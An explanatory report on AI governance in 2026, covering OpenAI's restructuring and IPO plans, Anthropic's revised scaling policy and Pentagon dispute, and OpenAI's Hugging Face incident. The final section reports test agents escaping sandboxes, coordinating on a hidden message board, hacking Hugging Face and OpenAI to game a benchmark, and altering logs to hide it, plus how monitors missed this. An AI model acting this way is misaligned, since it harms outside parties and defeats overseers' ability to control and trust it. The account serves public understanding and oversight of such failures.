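The jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours. It found only that he had sued too late, as OpenAI had argued. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that he had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment. Musk said he had grasped the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but OpenAI had created its capped-profit company in 2019, five years before he sued. The judge accepted the verdict immediately.

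Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He was right that the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The verdict removed a threat to the new structure, but it isn't evidence that the restructuring was fair to the nonprofit. The attorneys general's reviews are more useful on that question because their advisers examined the terms.

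### Waiting for the stock market

With ordinary shares, OpenAI could also sell stock to the public. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a listing, which it expected to complete that year. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) described reports that month that Altman might wait for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November Brockman also expected the company to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

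By December 2026 OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027 and was having trouble raising money. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI tried in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time to join. OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in the year but was spending billions every month. Its latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, which had gone public in November. One investor in both companies called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing, according to UDN's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*.

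In response to doubters, OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70 percent in the third quarter, and it expects $105 billion in revenue in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026. Even so, OpenAI remains under pressure from investors after its restructuring, which has let it raise and spend much more. It now has to persuade them to invest more often and in larger amounts.

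### Whether the new structure is stronger

Defenders of the new structure can point out that the old one failed the only time the directors tested it. The nonprofit's control means little if the company can't pay for computing power, and ordinary shares have made it easier to raise money. In his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised the deal for keeping a nonprofit in control while giving OpenAI "the flexibility it needs to compete". The foundation also has outside support, because two attorneys general now have written commitments they can try to enforce. No official stepped in to help the old board during those five days in 2023. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", which Not For Private Gain quoted approvingly when comparing the deal with the first plan.

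The Safety and Security Committee's power may also be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Holding back a model for two months would annoy investors and some employees, but it would be very unlikely to make 700 people threaten to resign. The directors of 2023 could only complain to Altman or remove him, while Kolter's committee has options in between, such as delaying a model.

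The critics reply that investors got nearly everything they wanted. The caps are gone, and although the foundation is supposed to oversee the company, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. Every member of the safety committee except Kolter was therefore also a director of the company the committee oversees. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and it has to train the directors every year in their separate duties. But a director who has approved an aggressive release schedule on the company's board is unlikely to oppose it later as an overseer. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect the foundation's independence.

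The foundation now also has a financial reason to avoid delays. Its stake grows as the company succeeds, which Taylor presents as an advantage. At the October 2025 valuation, a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost the foundation $13 billion, more than half of what it has promised to spend. The old nonprofit would also have gained from success, but mostly from profits so large that they were a distant prospect. Anthropic instead gave the power to elect directors to a trust with no financial stake in the company.

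Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the company. This goes a little too far, since the directors did try to impose their judgement in 2023, and the attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control in 2025. But OpenAI's own board had planned to give up that control, which supports a narrower version of his claim, that the nonprofit has depended on outsiders to defend its position against the people running it.

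The October 2025 deal did little to fix the weakness that defeated the board in 2023. The foundation can still replace the company's directors, and the directors can still dismiss Altman, but employees can still leave together in response. They now have more rivals to go to and hold more valuable shares. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, its share price could fall within minutes of the announcement of Altman's dismissal, before the directors had explained why.

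## Anthropic in February 2026, when it dropped a pause pledge and kept limits on military use

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause AI development, which had never yet forced it to stop anything. The same day, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to lift the company's limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused and lost its military business, so keeping the limits soon became very expensive. There is no sign that either decision caused the other.

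### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Two years later the company published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a safety framework modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, was a set of safeguards for models of a certain degree of danger. A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, required ASL-3 safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards.

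In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its framework. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, finds the commitment in every version of the framework before 2026. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

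The pause pledge always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was likely. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying that it might also lower its safeguards if an ordinary competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

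Anthropic also made smaller changes that eased its obligations. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it activated ASL-3 that same month. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by one employee was unlikely to lead to this. That may well be right, but narrowing a standard in the month the company has to meet it invites suspicion. Rasmussen expected safety margins to shrink through a series of small, well-argued exceptions of this kind.

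### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The stricter conditions are now mostly recommendations. Anthropic thinks every developer of a very dangerous model should have to make a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe, but it wrote of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

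Its remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In February this meant a model that Anthropic believed could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It promised to delay such a model in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
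- **Every rival is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, it will wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic has no obligation to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, although race models predict the most danger in that situation. It also looks like the most likely situation, since leads have become so short. Even when Anthropic has a clear lead, its obligation can run out before the safety work is finished. For example, if it is four months ahead and needs six months to make a model safe, its rivals will have caught up after four months, and it may then proceed.

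Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Another is to get better at breaking its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders who look for flaws through its bug bounty. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them by starting some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Both steps were useful, but outsiders can't use either to judge whether a safeguard works.

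In the more demanding Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic has to describe what its models can do, which safeguards it uses, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify that risk. If the argument that its models add little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors, both have to approve the report. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the risk. None of its models met that condition in February.

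The public should therefore learn more about Anthropic's models than it did under the old policy. Readers of a Risk Report could learn that Anthropic considers a model dangerous and is going ahead with it, even though the 2023 promise would have required the company to stop.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. The trust gained the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also stated that it could still pause whenever it thought it should, which Anthropic (2026) called a clarification of what had always been true. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in July, the company went slightly further and said it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that its promises don't cover. That is a statement of intent,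 and nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it. The company did delay training in November 2026.

Anthropic also weakened its commitment to share the full Risk Reports with staff. In February it had promised to share them with all employees who have regular security clearance. From July it had to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest would get a redacted version. Anthropic said it was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. But it had been relying on employees to notice if the public version hid too much, and fewer of them can now do so.

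The July revision also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. If AI tools doubled the speed of AI research, but progress would otherwise have halved because the easy discoveries were running out, overall progress would stay constant and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It argues that it wants to catch runaway recursive self-improvement, which steady progress is not. The reasoning makes sense, but the threshold also determines when the promises to delay apply, so Anthropic can change how much it has promised by changing the definition.

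### The case for and against pausing alone

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) justified the change by arguing that the overall risk from AI depends on all developers. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, it said, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said it had hoped governments would step in by the time models became this dangerous, but US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

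The company had also found that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are already available.

Finally, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which said that security able to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

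Anthropic's last reason is the strongest, because a company that promises to pause until it does something impossible has in effect promised to stop for good. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic could let outsiders decide or treat doubtful cases as dangerous, and it said it had been doing the latter.

Anthropic's argument about careless rivals depends on how long a pause lasts. A company that stopped for two years would probably fall far behind, while one that stopped for two months would lose a top ranking it might have lost anyway and could keep studying its existing models. The 2023 promise covered both long and short pauses, and Anthropic gave up both. Other developers also tend to think of themselves as the careful ones, so they can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

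Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the whole industry. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*, that companies had stalled regulation for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. He thought they could have escaped the race by asking governments to turn their voluntary promises into law. He considered Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. This is a little harsh on Anthropic, which had publicly supported some regulation, but he identified a real weakness in voluntary promises, since the companies that make them can also rewrite them.

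Another complaint is that Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and could have said then if it meant to pause only when they did. Employees and legislators who took the promise at face value had reason to feel misled in 2026. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared, a lone pause among careless rivals, "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the promise until it did.

Dropping the pledge would have been worse if Anthropic had done it with a dangerous model waiting for release. The company considered keeping the pledge's wording and quietly defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for saying openly what it would no longer do, though the protection the pledge offered is still lost.

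### Rivals' clauses and shorter tests

Other developers had already made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar protocols. Two months later OpenAI added a more detailed clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It set four conditions:

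- It has to confirm rigorously that a rival has really released such a system.
- It has to judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It has to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- Its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, and it has to share information that supports this claim.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. If three companies had safeguards that scored 9, 7 and 3 on some scale, and the third released a dangerous model, the other two could each drop to just above 3. Each might truthfully say that its own change added little risk because the danger already existed, but the industry would have lost most of its protection.

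On paper, OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's version 3.0. OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released something, and must tell the public. Anthropic can go ahead without a rival's release, because it has promised to delay only when it is clearly ahead or when every rival is careful. But OpenAI judges whether its own conditions are met, and a company under pressure to release a model will find it easier to conclude that the extra risk is small.

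In April 2025, just before OpenAI published its clause, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the company's testing in reporting that staff and outside testers were getting only days to look for dangerous capabilities in new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some testers of the o3 model were to get less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months.

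OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The comparison with GPT-4 is not quite fair, because testers in 2022 had to invent many of the tests, which a company can now rerun in hours. But an automated test finds only what somebody already knows to look for, and the discovery two months into GPT-4's testing was something nobody had known to look for. A statement from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, also gave the anonymous sources some support. METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and would probably have got better performance out of the model with more effort.

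Google was also hurrying. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety documentation until April. None of these companies said it was lowering its standards because of competition. But the clauses and the shorter tests suggest that version 3.0 reflected pressure across the industry rather than weaker resolve at Anthropic alone.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

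Anthropic had worked with the US military more closely than most of its rivals. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its model Claude was the first frontier model the government allowed on its classified networks. The military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

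Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he demanded that Anthropic accept this wording. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates from a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

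OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours. It said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but Axios reported that critics thought the agreement allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

The Pentagon thinks a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for the use of force. Officials also worried that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, described the restrictions as much wider than Anthropic did. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC that Anthropic wouldn't allow battlefield management or weapons development, so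 weapons makers couldn't use Claude for the department's work.

In Anthropic's defense, one can argue that "lawful" is a weak limit on new technology. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before anyone could easily search and combine records about millions of people. A company that sells tools that do this has some responsibility for how buyers use them, and sellers in most markets may set conditions. The Pentagon was also free to buy from another company, which it soon did.

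Ending the contract would have settled the dispute. The supply chain label went much further because it also affected what military contractors could use. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The military continued to use Claude for a time, including in the war with Iran, according to CNBC. In May Michael called the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with.

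### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company in one case and permanently blocked the designation at issue. She found that the law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, didn't apply to Anthropic. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, and had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of it.

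The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law that covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence the majority accepted, which included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malice.

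Some of the evidence for the risk was weak. The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic had already fixed the refusals. The department had also skipped steps that the law requires before a designation, which the majority called a harmless error. But the judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and they deferred to him because national security was at stake.

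The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the majority in Washington thought the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. The government could have had both motives, since Anthropic was refusing the term and publicly explaining why.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the court would probably agree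 to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Without a new ruling, Anthropic entered December 2026 with one designation blocked and the other in force, which is enough to keep the company out of military work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was already moving to other companies' models. Contractors have to remove Claude from military projects when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, but they can still use it elsewhere.

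### What the refusal cost

The smallest reasonable estimate of Anthropic's loss is whatever remained of its $200 million contract. But when the company sued, it claimed that the government's actions would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, as Fudan University notes in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

No court has confirmed this figure, and Anthropic had a reason to make it large, because a company must show serious harm to get a judge to block a government order. Even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the contract, so most of the claimed loss would have to come from other agencies, contractors that dropped Claude, and private customers who avoided Anthropic because of the label. Some contractors probably did drop Claude as a precaution, but outsiders can't check how many.

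Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, its offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. The quarrel clearly didn't ruin the company, though its value might have grown faster without the label.

The listing gave the government a new way to hurt Anthropic, because officials' public criticism could now lower its share price. The morning after the listing, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Its shares had closed at $97.17 and were trading at around $87.63 before the market opened, down about 10 percent. They were already falling, so it is unclear how much his comment contributed.

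### Why one commitment outlasted the other

| | Promise to pause | Limits on military use |
|---|---|---|
| How specific was it? | Detailed for ASL-2 and ASL-3, mostly undefined for higher levels | Two named uses, with room to argue about "mass" and "fully autonomous" |
| Who could notice a breach? | Mainly Anthropic, which ran and interpreted the tests | The Pentagon, if Anthropic dropped a limit; perhaps nobody outside the military, if the military ignored one |
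| What did it cost to keep? | Little by 2026, but possibly Anthropic's place at the frontier later | A $200 million contract, and billions by Anthropic's own estimate |
| Could rivals take the business? | Yes, by continuing to train models | Yes, and OpenAI did so within hours |
| What happened to it? | Anthropic replaced it before it forced a pause | Anthropic kept it, and lost in one of two courts |

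Anthropic argued against pausing alone because rivals could take its place. The same argument should also count against its military limits, but Anthropic rejected it there. If a careful company refuses to serve the Pentagon, a less careful one will, and Americans may be no better protected from surveillance.

Anthropic could defend dropping the pause pledge while keeping its limits on military use. A company may refuse to build a surveillance system because it doesn't want to take part in surveillance, whatever anyone else does, but a pause is justified only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. Anthropic could also lose the Pentagon as a customer and still train its next model, while a long pause might have left it permanently behind the leading AI companies.

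Fudan University's analysis offers a less flattering explanation, that the two limits had become part of Anthropic's brand. Many customers dislike surveillance, but few would give the company credit for releasing a model late. The rush of downloads fits this view. But Anthropic kept the limits after it had begun to claim losses in the billions, and it could still have settled in September, when a listing was approaching. Concern for its reputation may have helped it refuse in February, but probably doesn't explain its conduct over the whole year.

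How each decision came about probably mattered too. Hegseth demanded a yes or no by a certain day on two easily understood uses, so Anthropic couldn't have given in unnoticed. Anthropic chose when to rewrite its safety policy, and did so in a long document that also contained real improvements. The board had to approve the new version after consulting the trust, but no outsider had to agree. Two attorneys general had been able to stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control in 2025, but no official had comparable power over Anthropic's promise. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they decide how strict it is and may change it if they explain why.

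Limits on military use may become harder to keep. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could now use the 2018 law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions interfere with its operations. If the ruling stands, a developer that writes such limits into a military contract risks being designated as well as losing the contract. The eight companies that had agreed to lawful operational use by May don't face that risk, and they have seen Anthropic designated after it refused.

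## OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, July to December 2026

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that a careful developer gains little by pausing while careless ones continue. OpenAI paused parts of its training that summer and again in September, without waiting for its rivals. But its first pause came only after AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers.

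### What the agents did

An agent is an AI system that can work on a task for hours or days without a person directing each step. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well they find and exploit software security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its released models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

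Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up. Some got onto the internet, left notes for each other on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network, and searched other companies' sites for answers. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board between 7 and 13 July. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 percent came from the unsolved 198.

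Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents already had the correct answers to the test they were cheating on, but some had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answers, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not help them cheat.

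The records that OpenAI published in August make it harder to believe early accounts that made the agents sound fairly innocent. Fortune (2026) had quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and had suggested that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating. According to the records, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but that the goal was a solution. Others tried to erase or alter their logs to hide the cheating. A few found the message board, described what was happening as unethical and refused to take part.

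### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that the company had informed law enforcement. It didn't know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's security software raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its research systems. By then the agents had spent several days attacking OpenAI itself, and they gained full control of one of its research clusters that day. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found credentials stolen from Hugging Face and warned it. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response, so on 20 July the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

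OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Altman called the breach "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to KEYT. KEYT also reported that the hack had led more than 1,300 employees across the industry to call for ways to slow AI development.

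OpenAI's own alarm alerted it to the attack on Hugging Face, but only six days after the attack had ended. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests soon after the alert and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family behind the attack, but then found another version still running on 29 July.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes three:

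- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July.** The agents had overloaded an internal service until it crashed. Staff discovered that the agents had also taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July.

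The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or didn't understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July and had a new board the same day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. This is fair, though the warnings were harder to interpret at the time. A test of hacking ability is bound to set off security alarms, so staff could easily regard another alarm as normal, as NASA's engineers had come to regard O-ring damage. OpenAI also knew that its newer models were persistent. In July it described another model that often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox in situations where earlier models would have stopped and returned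 to the user.

OpenAI gave no reason for the advice of 27 June, so outsiders can't tell whether a deadline or other production pressure influenced it. The responders may have given it only because they thought a badly behaved agent in a sandbox couldn't hurt anyone.

### What had failed in the organisation

None of the agents in these tests was supposed to have internet access. Isolation failed partly because many of them got software from the same internal service, which could reach the internet. OpenAI has since promised controls that don't rely on each other, so that one failure can't expose everything else.

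OpenAI's monitoring failed because it didn't cover the ExploitGym tests. The company already used AI systems to read its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce as they work, and to flag signs of cheating or sabotage. These monitors covered most of the coding agents that employees used and many of the big training runs, which OpenAI considered the riskiest work. The tests also lacked the instructions and controls that come with released products. OpenAI later found that these could make an agent more than 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings.

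OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with the incident in mind. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had received one two weeks before the attack and let the test continue.

The knowledge needed to understand that alert was spread across several teams. Security staff knew about intrusions and alignment researchers knew how models misbehave, but a group of agents that organised itself to cheat wasn't clearly either kind of problem. During the August pause, OpenAI moved employees to security, safety and alignment work. Those teams may have been too small, or there may just have been a lot to clean up.

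It was also unclear who should decide whether to stop a run. After the attack, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were inadequate. The on-call staff in June apparently had enough authority to advise against stopping, but the people with the best reason to stop may not have been part of the discussion.

### Two pauses and a model held back

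On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for succeeding, which can make it more capable but can also teach it to cheat. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

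The two reasons OpenAI gave were the attack and evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

On 20 September, another research model got limited internet access through a configuration error. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and this time it paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

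OpenAI spent the pause attacking its own defences with teams of agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers then released corrected versions. OpenAI said the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which doesn't rule out a more difficult route.

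OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI was shelving another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave it as an example of a model held back.

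| What OpenAI stopped | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | 5 to 7 July | Agents had crashed and taken over an internal service |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
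| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, still on hold on 18 November | Results of internal safety tests |

The stoppage in early July was the least useful, because it lasted only until OpenAI had repaired the damage it could see. In September the company assumed more weaknesses remained and looked for them before it restarted. That search showed that the July and August repairs hadn't been enough.

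### What OpenAI changed

The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects employees to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. Its monitors now page employees about these alerts at any hour. On 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the test, just as NASA's managers had wanted proof that launching Challenger was unsafe, but under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue.

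But an expectation is weaker than an automatic stop, because a tired employee at 3 a.m. may dismiss an alert too quickly, especially after ten false ones. OpenAI says it is working towards systems that shut down severe cases automatically. In November, its *Safety* page listed Control Room, a new way to track and stop AI workloads, which should make it easier to find every copy of a misbehaving model.

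OpenAI also began to write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. For a training run, it might argue that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could stop it before it did much damage. Each claim would need supporting test results. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reported that Altman said in September that OpenAI now prepares safety cases before certain reinforcement learning runs expected to make a model much more capable.

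A safety case might have helped prevent the attack, because the agents' unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind it. But a safety case written in June would have been wrong unless its author had heard what an internal team saw in May. The requirement Altman described was also for certain training runs, whereas the attack came from a test. OpenAI's November rules go further in this respect by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers.

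OpenAI writes and judges these arguments itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, may review them, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The committee can halt a release, but OpenAI's August posts about the pause don't mention the committee, and the technical report mentions it only for its part in overseeing the company's investigation and repairs. So it isn't clear whether the committee ever asked OpenAI to stop anything, or whether management decided and the committee agreed.

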